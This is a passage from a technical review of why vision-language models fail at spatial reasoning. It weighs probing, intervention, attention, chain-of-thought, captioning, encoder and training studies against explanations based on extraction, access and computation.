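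Zhao and colleagues then supplemented the true view with other information, including depth maps, panoramas, written descriptions of camera movements and maps from above. They report much higher scores, up to 79.3% with a panorama, but these may count as correct some answers that the extra information made wrong. For model-generated views, they state that the combined scores include every answer that was right with the generated view alone, plus any that became right with the extra information. The scores for true views seem to follow the same rule, since none of the 108 scores for an added kind of information, across two models and nine types of question, is lower than the score with the true view alone.

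Under such a rule, extra information cannot lower the combined score. GPT-6.1-sol missed 33.9% of the questions with the true view. If it had guessed at random on those questions and kept its other answers, the combined score would have been about 74.6%. The six kinds of added information gave combined scores between 72.7% and 79.3%. The panorama may well help, especially with questions about where there is open space, but the combined scores don't show how accurate the model would be if it received a panorama with every question.

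In practice nobody has the true view, so some systems generate one. *Test-Time Scaling with World Models for Spatial Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MindJourney, which pairs a VLM with a world model. The world model is a video generator that renders what a camera would see after a given movement. Starting from the photograph, it renders views after short steps forward and small turns. The VLM rates each view on whether the path is worth following further and whether the view helps answer the question. The system continues along the best paths, saves the most helpful views, and then gives them to the VLM with the original photograph.

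On the real photographs of SAT, a benchmark about the effects of movement, MindJourney raised GPT-4.1 from 67.3% to 82.6% and OpenAI's o1 from 74.6% to 84.7%. GPT-4.1 improved most on questions about another viewpoint, from 36.0% to 66.6%. These older models could evidently use a view that they had failed to construct on their own. But the system also lets the VLM examine the scene many more times, so the gain doesn't come only from the new pictures. With a different world model, o1 reached only 77.3% overall and fell from 82.6% to 65.2% on questions about moving objects, perhaps because a generator that moves only the camera adds nothing useful there.

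The benefit nearly disappeared when Zhao and colleagues tried MindJourney with GPT-6.1-sol on IMAGIREP. On questions about the end of a walk, it scored 58.4%, compared with 57.2% from the starting photograph alone and 66.1% with the true view. A single view generated by a different world model lowered accuracy to 54.7%. That model's camera typically ended up 1.4 metres and 14 degrees off, on walks that were typically 4.2 metres long. An error of that size can change which object is nearest. Zhao and colleagues' own system, GEARS, keeps the VLM's original answer when a generated view doesn't change it, and otherwise chooses which kind of evidence to use. It scored 61.4%, still below the 66.1% with the true view.

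## What measurements inside the models show

Researchers try to distinguish the extraction explanation from the access explanation by examining activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Giving the model a correct description or a true view can't distinguish the two.

### Reading a fact and testing whether it matters

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers which side of the book the cup is on. They show it several hundred photographs, some with the cup on the left and some with it on the right. Each time, they save the activation h of one token at one layer, for example the word "cup" in the question. They then fit a simple formula, the probe, that predicts the side from those numbers:

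ŷ = W·h + b

Here ŷ is the predicted side, and fitting adjusts W and b to match the predictions to the known answers as closely as possible. The researchers then test the probe on new photographs and compare it with a probe trained on shuffled answers. A probe can also predict a distance or, as in BedBench, a number of blocks.

Even when a probe can decode a fact from a model's activations, the model may not use that fact. The probe may also have learned something that is only correlated with the fact. For example, if lamps usually hang above tables, a probe can predict "above" from the word "lamp" without any information from the picture.

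In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation inside the model and test whether the answer changes. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, using Qwen2-VL-7B and rows of three coloured squares. In one run, the question was about the leftmost square, which was red. In a second run, with different colours, it was about the third square, which was black. The researchers copied the activation of the last prompt token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

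Copying the activation at layers 0 to 19 left the answer at "red". At layers 20 to 22, the answer became "blue", the colour of the third square in the first picture. From layer 23 on, it became "black". So the activation in layers 20 to 22 held a position ("third"), and the model looked up the colour afterwards. A probe might have found both the position and the colour in the same layers without showing which came first.

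### Spatial IDs

Kang and colleagues, whose mirror-image swaps suggested that a location becomes attached to an object's word in the middle layers, went on to isolate what gets attached. They placed computer-generated objects in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid, over natural backgrounds, and asked questions such as "Is there a cup?" For each cell (i, j), they calculated

ID(i, j) = activation of "cup" with the cup in cell (i, j) − average activation of "cup" over all 16 cells

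The subtraction removes what the model computes for a cup regardless of its location. Averaging the result over many kinds of object leaves a "spatial ID", a pattern that represents only the location. In 11 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the 16 IDs form an approximate grid, and the activation for the word "left" is closer to the IDs of the left-hand cells.

To test whether the IDs affect the models' answers, Kang and colleagues added them to the activations of object words while the models answered questions about real photographs. They chose the IDs most likely to reverse each answer. In the median model, this reversed the preference between the correct answer and its opposite in about 64% of cases. Random changes of the same size did so in 29.5%, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model. The difference between the two rates is good evidence that the IDs can control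 left-or-right answers.

The results for depth are less clear. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the IDs that changed answers about height also changed answers about depth. Objects farther away often appear higher in a photograph, so "higher" could be a useful cue for "behind". But the paper's steering results link "above" with "in front", while its text elsewhere groups "above" with "behind", so it is unclear whether LLaVA had learned a useful cue or a mistaken one.

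The IDs can also help show which stage failed. Kang and colleagues measured how far each object word's activation lay along the grid's horizontal and vertical directions, which gives the location the model assigned to the object. If these locations are wrong and the answer agrees with them, the language stage handled bad information correctly. Wrong answers tended to come with wrong locations in both models they examined, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B.

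The researchers then blurred either the object or another part of the photograph and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. In LLaVA, wrong answers depended more on areas away from the object than right answers did, so the researchers suspect its encoder. In Llama, right and wrong answers didn't differ in this way, so they suspect the step after the encoder.

However, the blurring test changes the pixels and measures the final answer, so every stage in between affects the result, not just the encoder. If LLaVA's language model used the wrong image patches, its answers would depend on the wrong part of the photograph even with a perfect encoder.

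### What leaves the encoder

A probe placed right after the connector is a more direct test of extraction. Cui and colleagues trained such probes on 90 images of three objects in a row or column. On 30 new images, the probes identified almost perfectly whether a token belonged to the first, second or third object. The encoder had therefore preserved the order of the objects.

The probes also gave consistent results on background tokens, in strips lined up with the objects. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder spreads layout information across the whole picture. It could also mean that the probes partly detect each patch's position in the picture, which is much easier to preserve than a relation between objects. Either way, amplifying the encoder's location signal in all image tokens corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about complex photographs. The signal must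 have been present but too weak to decide those answers, which fits the access explanation.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, found another sign that an object's location isn't stored only in the image tokens covering it. In 614 photographs of paired objects, they replaced the tokens covering one object with an average image token before passing the input to the language model. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score for drawing an accurate box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on how the two objects were related fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Replacing the tokens in a slightly wider area lowered that accuracy to 89.7%.

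The surrounding tokens may have supplied the missing location. The photograph's framing may also have helped, since an object on the right of the picture probably has the missing one to its left. A model's failure to give accurate coordinates is therefore weak evidence that it lacks information about the layout. Liu and colleagues report similar stability for LLaVA-1.5 7B, but that model started at 24.8% on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

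In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) studied the text side of the problem. They found a different kind of loss from the one in the title, which suggests that spatial information disappears in deeper layers. They changed one relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and left the picture alone. They then checked whether a probe trained on the original captions could identify the new relation from the activations of CLIP's text encoder. Their score is the probe's accuracy minus chance, so the highest possible score is about 0.94 for relations and 0.92 for colours.

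| Where the probe reads | Spatial relation | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word itself | 0.930 | 0.917 |
| The single vector that summarises the caption | 0.070 | 0.312 |
| A plain count of the words in the caption | 0.372 | 0.332 |

The relation is easy to read at its own word but nearly unreadable in the summary vector. The summary position scores low at every layer, with a peak of 0.097 at layer 4, so the information is lost when the encoder compresses the caption into one vector, rather than building up there and then vanishing. Caption length accounts for part of the loss, since most captions had five sentences. With only the edited sentence, the summary vector scored 0.487, still about half of what word counts achieved.

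CLIP's text encoder produces almost identical summary vectors for a caption with "on" and the same caption with "beneath". Training an image encoder to match those vectors therefore does little to teach it to distinguish the two arrangements, which supports the suspicion that learning from captions discards spatial detail. This isn't a measurement of how VLMs such as LLaVA process pictures, because they use CLIP's image encoder without its text encoder. In the language model of LLaVA-1.5 7B, Garg and Shani found that the last prompt token retained little information about either relations or colours, with no clear difference between the two.

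### When a location starts to change the answer

The shifting experiment by Wang and Xu, mentioned earlier, tests at which layers a location begins to affect the answer. Their questions ask which quarter of the picture an object is in. For each quarter, they averaged the activations of the object's word over many pictures to get a typical pattern C. Then they shifted the activation h of the word in a new picture:

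h ← h + α(C_target − C_source)

To move a cup from the top left to the bottom right, for example, the researchers subtracted the typical top-left pattern and added the typical bottom-right one. The strength of the shift, α, was 5 in the main tests. They counted how many more answers switched to the target quarter after this shift than after a random shift of the same size.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the shift switched an extra 15.6% of answers at layer 16 of 28. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it switched 8.9% at layer 32 of 64. So most answers didn't change even at the most sensitive layers. In most models, a similar shift for colour had its largest effect four to eight layers earlier.

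The shift had almost no effect in the early layers of all ten models, so Wang and Xu conclude that the location is available there but not yet used. But they didn't separately measure how readable the location was in each model's early layers. If the model writes the location into the object's word only in the middle layers, as the mirror-image swaps suggest, it may overwrite a change made in an earlier layer.

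Written reasoning changed the result sharply. The table gives the extra percentage of answers that switched under three instructions. Each model's figures come from the layer where the third instruction had its largest effect.

| Model | Answer with only the letter | Think step by step | First describe where the object is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.9 | 8.1 | 13.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
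| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 40.3 |

When the instruction was "Let's think step by step", the effect nearly vanished in eight of the ten models. It returned in all ten when the instruction asked the model to describe what it saw, so written reasoning in general can't be what removed it. This might help explain why a chain of thought sometimes lowers spatial accuracy.

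Despite the near-zero figures, the location evidently still reached the answer, either later or by another route. Wang and Xu measured the preference among the four answer letters right after the prompt, when a model told to reason step by step is about to start an explanation. When they let three models reason first and measured the preference just before the model gave its letter, the shift did favour the target quarter. In another test, three models wrote full answers with step-by-step reasoning, and shifting the object's word towards a wrong quarter lowered their accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points.

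A large causal effect on a model's next token may not carry over to its full written answer. In Janus-Pro-7B, an open model from DeepSeek, the shift switched up to 40.3% more of the immediate answers, the largest effect in the table. But when Janus wrote out its answers in full, shifting towards wrong quarters left its accuracy unchanged, while the same test lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 points in the other nine models. Wang and Xu suggest that Janus produces its written answers through a process that their shift doesn't affect.

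### Where attention falls

In a language model, attention moves information between tokens, with weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured these weights in LLaVA-1.5 and found that image tokens made up about 90% of the input but received only about 10% of the attention.

Raising the weights of all image tokens equally didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the imbalance alone doesn't explain the errors. Accuracy depended more on where in the picture the attention fell. In the middle layers, the model's attention overlapped more with the objects in the question when it answered correctly. At layer 17, on simple photographs with two objects, a randomly chosen right answer had more overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. LLaVA was also more accurate on some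 relations than on others, so part of this link may come from differences between relations if attention patterns vary with them too.

Chen and colleagues then developed AdaptVis, a method that adjusts the model's attention according to its confidence in its answer. When confidence is high, AdaptVis concentrates attention on the image patches that already receive the most, and when confidence is low, it spreads attention more widely. It needs no training, though its settings have to be tuned for each kind of image. AdaptVis raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 48.2% to 98.2% on one set of simple photographs, but only from 41.8% to 47.7% on photographs of everyday scenes with two named objects.

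Some of the large gain may come from correcting a preference for certain answers. The models were more confident about "left" and "right" than about "on" and "under", so a rule based on confidence could shift answers from one group to the other. But the simple photographs show the same objects in all four arrangements, and the share of sets in which LLaVA-1.6 got all four right rose from 0% to 57%. It couldn't have done that without information from the picture, so for these images the encoder had supplied the relation and the original model had failed to use it.

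LLaVA-1.5 also improved on the simple photographs, from 60.3% to 84.9%, but hardly at all on the everyday scenes. This is compatible with the fault that Kang and colleagues suspected in its encoder, since they used everyday scenes. The encoder may recover the layout of two objects on a clear background but fail when the scene is cluttered.

*Seeing but Not Believing*, a study of visual questions in general, found that deeper layers often attend to the correct evidence even when the answer is wrong. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) proposes that image tokens have such large values that they overwhelm the position codes, and reports better spatial answers after scaling the tokens down. *Attention in Space* (2026) found that only a few attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention mechanism, specialise in spatial tasks. Disabling those heads lowered accuracy, and strengthening them raised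 it. These remedies don't change the encoder, so any real gain from them supports the access explanation.

### Readable, but not from the picture

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that a successful probe followed by a successful intervention can still lead to the wrong conclusion. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B two-option questions about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, then repeated the questions with a grey image of the same size.

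| Direction | Accuracy with the picture | Accuracy with a grey image | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.4% | 49.4% | 84.9% |
| Above or below | 58.5% | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| In front or behind | 31.4% | 45.1% | 77.2% |

The probe did best on above and below, where the model's own answers were only a little better than guessing. Strengthening the "above or below" signal inside the model raised accuracy from 59% to 79%, but it raised accuracy by almost as much with the grey image (19 points instead of 21). The probe's results suggest that the model has knowledge it fails to use, but the gain with the grey image makes this less certain.

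This result refutes the claim that the intervention released visual knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the model had none. Liao and colleagues say that the probe and the intervention both drew on a preference for "above". But strengthening that preference would have lowered accuracy, because "above" was the correct answer to only 31% of the questions and the model already gave it for nearly all of those. A constant preference also can't distinguish "above" questions from "below" questions, which the probe did 94% of the time. The probe must have used something that varied between questions, perhaps the names of the objects, as with lamps and tables, or perhaps the picture. If it was the picture, the model had the information but didn't use it, which would be an access failure. Testing the probe with grey images would help show which it was.

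For depth, the model did worse with the picture than without it, and Liao and colleagues conclude that it interprets a real depth cue backwards. They tested 14 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and every capable one scored at or below chance on depth. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged depth correctly on two other benchmarks. The meaning of "in front" in the answer key may therefore be the opposite of the one the models use, much as Hausa speakers use it differently from English speakers. That would also explain why larger models in the same family often scored lower. Replacing the words with "closer" and "farther" didn't help (32.7%), but that result can't rule out a reversed key unless the key is also checked against measured distances.

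The grey-image test casts more doubt on the height and depth results than on the other evidence for spatial IDs. The left and right results passed the test, and the mirror-image swaps insert activations from a real picture. For height and depth, steering a model towards "above" or "in front" shows that its answer can be changed, but the model may still not take that answer from the image.

### One step or several

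If perception and inference really fail separately, their errors might arise in different parts of the network. Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, looked for such a difference in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers. They compared two kinds of question:

- Single-step questions require one judgement about two named objects, such as whether a cat is behind a laptop.
- Multi-step questions require finding one object through another, such as naming the furniture to the right of the white refrigerator.

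Researchers disabled one part of the network at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell for each question. They compared the falls for questions the model had answered correctly with those for questions it had answered incorrectly. They attribute the errors to the parts where this difference was large.

For single-step questions, the clearest differences were in the feedforward networks at the tokens covering the objects. This suggests that the errors arise as the model computes each object's position. For multi-step questions, the clearest difference was in the attention that the answer token pays to the object in layers 28 to 35. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has located the object by then but keeps attending to its appearance instead of computing the spatial relation.

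Blocking the late attention separates wrong answers from right ones only weakly. It lowered the log-probability by 0.298 on average for wrong answers and 0.164 for right ones, a standardised difference of 0.32. If both distributions were normal with equal spread, a randomly chosen wrong answer would show a larger fall than a randomly chosen right one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The strongest single-step result, a standardised difference of 0.81, corresponds to about 72%.

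Blocking late attention to the object also made the correct answer less likely, and the drop was larger on questions the model got wrong. The attention was therefore helping, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it harms the answer. A simpler possible explanation for the larger drop is that the model was already confident on the questions it got right, since a probability near 100% doesn't fall much when one layer loses access to one object.

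The two kinds of question also don't match perception and inference as this report defines them. The furniture to the right of the refrigerator is visible in the picture, and some questions in the multi-step group are as simple as "Where is the girl?" None of the questions requires the model to take another viewpoint or predict a change. At most, the study separates one perceptual judgement from a chain of them. It also compares yes-or-no questions from one dataset with open questions from another. The multi-step result didn't appear when Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaVA-1.5 7B.

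### Extraction or access

For left and right in simple scenes, the evidence better supports the access explanation. Cui and colleagues could read the order of objects from the connector's output, and AdaptVis got correct answers from LLaVA without changing its encoder. For cluttered scenes, the evidence is mixed and depends on the encoder. Gupta and colleagues found that the image tokens of different objects were about four times as easy to tell apart in Qwen2.5-VL-3B as in LLaVA-1.5 7B, whose encoder comes from CLIP. A fault in LLaVA's encoder may therefore not exist in newer models.

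Failures of extraction may still explain errors about distance, size and the direction an object faces. The experiments that changed one step of a question pointed to missing distances as a likely cause of errors, but these internal studies mostly test which side or quarter of the picture an object is in. A model can get that from the position of a patch, but it can't get the distance in centimetres between a cup and a book that way. A probe that finds "left" at the encoder's output is therefore no evidence that "20 cm" is there too.

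All the models in these studies are open, because outside researchers can't read or change the activations of proprietary systems. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results come from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. The FlowBench results suggest that the strongest models now make few left-and-right errors, the errors these studies explain best.

These studies hardly test the computation explanation, because none of them probes for a transformed layout, such as the positions of the cup and bowl as seen from the opposite chair.

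## Whether longer reasoning and extra training close the gap

Researchers have tried to improve VLMs' spatial answers by having the models reason longer, replacing the vision encoder and training on spatial tasks. A gain from one of these remedies is some evidence of what was wrong, but not proof, because a model that scores higher after training may only have learned which answers are typical, as the text-only model trained on VSI-Bench's questions did.

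A real gain does not rule out other causes of failure. Suppose a model has two independent faults. It misplaces the chair in 30% of scenes and fails to rotate the layout in 40%, so it gets 42% of questions right (0.7 × 0.6). Training that fixes only the rotation raises the score to 70%, which looks like a strong case for the computation explanation. Training that fixes only the placement raises it to 60%, which looks like a fair case for extraction.

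### Thinking step by step

*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) found that a chain of thought usually makes open-weight models less accurate, though it should help if they have the geometry but too few steps to work with it. The study tested 17 models on 13 multiple-choice benchmarks, of which seven mostly cover flat relations in single images and six cover depth, multiple views or movement. The models answered once with a plain instruction and once with an instruction to write out their thinking first, which lowered accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points.

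Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 59.7% when it wrote out its steps. It dropped on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, most of all on the 3D half of CV-Bench (from 83.8% to 76.1%). Averaging the published scores by group gives a loss of about 3 points for both the 2D benchmarks and the others. If writing out steps harmed perception but helped inference, the model should have done better on the others than on the 2D benchmarks.

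Extra training in reasoning didn't solve the problem. Developers made eight of the models by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason step by step. Seven scored below the original model answering directly, and the eighth, Vision-G1, beat it by only 0.6 points. Six of the eight scored higher when told not to reason, each by less than 2 points.

Kancheti and colleagues propose that as a model writes out its reasoning, it relies less on the picture and more on what is usually true. To test this, they replaced every picture with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was the correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time when it answered directly but only 43.4% when it reasoned first. The eight reasoning models chose it between 5.6% and 47.7% of the time. One of them, ViGoRL, gave pixel coordinates for a cave entrance and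 some trees in a grey picture, then concluded that the cave was below the trees.

The drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the better evidence, because only the instruction changed. The reasoning models may have scored low partly because their training rewarded them for always giving an answer. A model that invents details when the picture is missing also may not do so when it has the picture.

Access fits the loss best of the four explanations. The encoder produces the same output whether the model is told to answer directly or to reason first, so geometry lost in the encoder can't explain why reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 37% of the questions even when it answered directly, and this experiment doesn't explain those errors.

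The result also doesn't extend clearly to OpenAI's models. A chain of thought raised the averages of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini by 0.1 to 0.5 points, and lowered those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano by 0.7 and 1.2. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that shorter reasoning protects these models, since GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 3,600. But GPT-5 models can also reason in hidden text before they answer, so the plain instruction may not have stopped them from reasoning, and the 350 visible characters may be only a small part of what they wrote.

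Hoehing, Maniparambil and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* that only top reasoning models can solve the spatial-relation tasks in their benchmark. This is compatible with the finding of Kancheti and colleagues, though it seems to contradict it, because Kancheti and colleagues compared each model with itself, whereas a top reasoning model differs from a weaker model in size, training data and encoder as well as in reasoning.

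### Describing the picture first

The order of the steps may matter more than their number. In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Gomez and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe each picture in a separate conversation and told it to mention what each object was and where. The model then answered the question from these descriptions alone. The pictures showed computer-generated everyday objects on plain backgrounds, with each object in one quarter of the frame.

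| Task (chance level) | Pictures only | Own captions only | Own captions and pictures | True captions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say which quarter an object is in (25%) | 33.3% | 73.3% | 58.0% | 99.3% |
| Compare the locations of two objects (50%) | 55.3% | 72.7% | 51.0% | 99.3% |
| Name an object's category (13%) | 74.7% | 76.7% | 65.0% | 80.7% |
| Hardest combined tasks about location (7%) | 29.3% | 46.7% | 36.5% | 61.3% |

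The standard prompt already suggested a chain of thought, so the first column doesn't show how the model does without reasoning. With that prompt, the model's answers about location were close to guessing. It did far better when answering from its own captions, so it must often have had the location and failed to use it, as the access explanation predicts. Captions made little difference to how well it named objects.

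Weng and colleagues call the results with the model's own captions and with true captions comparable, but the scores differ by about 26 points on the two simple location tasks. The model's captions were presumably wrong in those cases, and the experiment can't show whether the encoder had lost the location or the model had failed to put it into words. The computation explanation may also account for some of the errors in the last row, where the tasks combine several pictures with logical conditions. The model got 39% of those tasks wrong even when every caption was true.

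Adding the pictures back alongside the captions lowered accuracy on all four tasks, even though the model still had the captions. Weng and colleagues suspect that the images compete for the model's attention. This could explain why an ordinary chain of thought, which the model writes with the picture still in its input, helps so little. Their explanation is also consistent with Wang and Xu's finding that "Let's think step by step" nearly removed the influence of an object's location on the next token, and that an instruction to describe the location restored it.

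The instruction to mention locations made the task easier by telling the model what to look for. The task also tested one of the simplest spatial facts, which quarter of a plain picture an object occupies. A model that can't tell how far a cup is from a book won't write a useful caption about that distance, even in a separate conversation.

### Replacing the encoder

None of these prompts changes the vision encoder. If the extraction explanation is right, an encoder that learns to preserve local detail should give better spatial answers than CLIP or SigLIP. Alam, Murali and colleagues tested this in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) by rebuilding LLaVA-1.5 7B with four encoders and training every version on the same data. CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images to captions. SigLIP2 also learns to predict hidden parts of the image, mostly late in training. AIMv2 learns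 from the start to generate image patches as well as text.

They also varied how the encoder represents each patch's position. Many VLMs number the patches in one long sequence. In the table photograph, which is 64 patches wide, the patch to the right of the cup would be one step away and the patch directly below it 64 steps away. A two-dimensional code called 2D-RoPE represents the row and column separately, so both neighbours are one step away. Each cell in the table below gives the score without 2D-RoPE, then the score with it.

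| Encoder | VSR (true or false relations) | CV-Bench 2D | TopViewRS (maps seen from above) | CountBenchQA (counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.8 → 57.2 | 49.0 → 44.3 | 38.4 → 28.3 | 46.8 → 29.0 |
| SigLIP | 54.9 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 34.9 → 29.5 | 58.1 → 48.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 37.1 → 33.0 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
| AIMv2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 33.9 → 33.8 | 73.9 → 71.9 |

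The largest improvement is in counting, where AIMv2 scored 27 points higher than CLIP. This gain may not be general, because the two encoders scored 71.0 and 70.7 on TallyQA, another counting benchmark. Alam and colleagues suggest that the captions used to train AIMv2 were unusually good for counting, in which case the gain would come from the training data as much as from the objective.

Scores on relations and layouts hardly improved. In Alam and colleagues' table, the original CLIP version is ahead on both CV-Bench 2D and TopViewRS, although they credit AIMv2 with the best score among their versions on the first and SigLIP2 on the second. CLIP also stayed ahead on MMVP, a set of image pairs chosen because CLIP confuses them. For all four encoders, the two-dimensional position code raised VSR scores by 1 to 4 points but lowered scores on counting and maps. It may have disrupted encoders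 that had learned to work with a different code, so these losses don't show that two-dimensional positions are useless to an encoder trained with them from the start.

This is weak support for the extraction explanation. If caption matching were the main reason for errors about left and right, AIMv2 should have clearly beaten CLIP on VSR, but without the new code it led by only 0.4 points. All these versions scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.1. Qwen2.5-VL had different and much larger training data, so its lead can't be attributed to any single component. The benchmarks also barely test distance or the direction an object faces, where information lost by the encoder is more likely to matter.

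### Perception before reasoning

Another approach keeps the architecture and teaches the skills in order. *SpatialLadder* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that models fail because they learn spatial reasoning directly, without a foundation in perception. The team, at Zhejiang University, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 26,610 examples in three stages. The model first learned to draw boxes around the objects in a question. It then practised seven tasks, including size, distance and direction, on single images, sets of views and videos. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for giving correct answers, with reasoning, in a set format.

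A small experiment with 200 questions about direction motivated the work. The original model got 36.5% right, 41.5% when the pictures had boxes around the objects, and 46.0% when the boxes also contained arrows showing direction. Li and colleagues conclude that the model could reason but lacked the perception to do so. But it still got more than half the questions wrong with both objects and their directions marked, so failing to find the objects can't have been its main problem. After training, it got 82.0% right without hints and 83.5% with all of them.

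Overall, the score on three benchmarks close to the training data rose from 38.8% to 62.3%. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points without the second stage, the practice on spatial tasks, but by only 1.8 points without the first stage, the perception training that was supposed to be the foundation. Removing the single-image and multi-view examples lowered accuracy by 16.4 points, so the variety of the practice seems to have mattered much more than the perception training.

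The gains on VSI-Bench fit the measurement explanation. Scores rose from 17.3 to 61.7 on object size and from 32.9 to 63.5 on counting, tasks on which a model can learn typical answers without using the visual input. The score on relative direction, which is harder to guess, went from 44.2 to 44.8. Li and colleagues adapted their training questions from VSI-Bench's templates, which makes it more likely that the model learned typical answers.

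On three benchmarks further from the training data, average accuracy rose by 7.2 points, from 43.6% to 50.8%. On ViewSpatial-Bench, accuracy on questions from another person's viewpoint rose from 32.0% to 48.5%, while accuracy on questions from the camera's viewpoint stayed at about 39.5%. Practice at taking another viewpoint apparently transferred to new questions, as the computation explanation predicts, although the model may instead have learned which frame of reference such questions intend. The lack of improvement from the camera's viewpoint is odd, because accuracy on direction questions from that viewpoint had risen from 36.6% to 82.4% on the team's own single-image test. The two sets of questions aren't identical, but a general improvement in judging direction should have shown up in both.

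### Specialists on unfamiliar tasks

A sharper test of transfer is to train on one spatial task and test on another with the same objects. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PURESPACE*, using stepped solids made of blocks. In the three tasks, a network must choose the picture that shows the same solid rotated, the view of it from above, or the piece that would complete it to make a cube. They trained a separate network on each task and tested it on all three. The table gives accuracy when the wrong options differ a lot from the right one, with chance at 25%.

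| Trained on | Rotation | View from above | Completing the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 96.6% | 34.1% | 22.5% |
| View from above | 23.8% | 99.8% | 70.3% |
| Completing the cube | 26.1% | 25.9% | 99.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the specialists learned patterns specific to their task and scored at chance on the others. One clear exception is the network trained on views from above, which scored 70.3% on completing the cube and 67.1% when the wrong options were hard to tell apart.

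The specialists, however, are small image networks rather than VLMs. They turn each picture into a list of numbers and choose the option whose list is closest to that of the original solid. They never receive the question, so a network trained on rotation gets no signal that it should now look for a view from above, and it is almost bound to fail on the new task. The result does show that a network can reach almost 100% on a "mental rotation" test by matching pictures, without general spatial ability. A VLM's high score after training on one kind of question may likewise not reflect general spatial ability.

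Training VLMs on simple shapes seems to transfer a little to real photographs. *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs* (2026) reports that training only on basic 3D shapes improved results on real-photograph benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gain on CV-Bench 2D was 1.4%.

*PURESPACE* also offers a remedy that doesn't train the VLM. A separate network reads the solid's dimensions from the picture, a language model determines which view the question requires, and a graphics program draws that view. The VLM only has to pick the option that matches the drawing. This raised GPT-4o's score from 36.3% to 97.4% on the easier questions and from 44.5% to 87.6% on the harder ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is seeing, not thinking. But the graphics program also does the rotation, so the gain could come from giving the VLM the correct geometry, from sparing it the rotation,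 or from both.

A smaller detail is better evidence that the failure lies in extraction. On the harder rotation questions, where a wrong option may differ from the right one by a single shifted corner, Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 34.8% even when given the drawing. GPT-4o scored 79.8% with the same drawings, so most of them must have been good enough. Qwen3-VL-8B only had to compare pictures, and it failed because it couldn't see the difference between them.

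### Finding the view that doesn't fit

These remedies mostly concern small or older models. In *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried several of them on GPT-6 Astra Pro, one of the strongest models of late 2026. Their benchmark, SSoN, shows four computer-generated views of a room. Three show the same scene from different positions, and the fourth shows it after an object has been moved, turned, swapped, removed or altered, or the whole room has been mirrored. The model must say which view doesn't fit and why. Some of the unchanged views are distractors in which an object is hidden or newly visible, which makes the scene look changed.

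GPT-6 Astra Pro chose the right view in 39.7% of the 1,000 questions, and in 34.9% it also gave a valid explanation. The other five models scored between 14.3% and 24.2%, below the 25% expected from random choice, because the distractors misled them. GPT-6 Astra Pro's accuracy varied with the kind of change, from 92.1% when two objects had swapped places to 27.2% when one had moved and 7.2% when one had turned.

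Cao and colleagues then tried to help the model on 100 selected questions, with these results:

| Help given | Right view | Right view and valid explanation | Moved objects | Turned objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 24% | 12% | 2 of 20 | 2 of 18 |
| Advice on comparing views | 40% | 23% | 4 of 20 | 3 of 18 |
| Advice, and describe the room first | 37% | 29% | 4 of 20 | 4 of 18 |
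| Advice, and a list of possible changes | 48% | 34% | 5 of 20 | 4 of 18 |
| Build a 3D reconstruction with tools | 47% | 34% | 3 of 20 | 3 of 18 |
| Advice, and true camera data | 61% | 48% | 14 of 20 | 7 of 18 |

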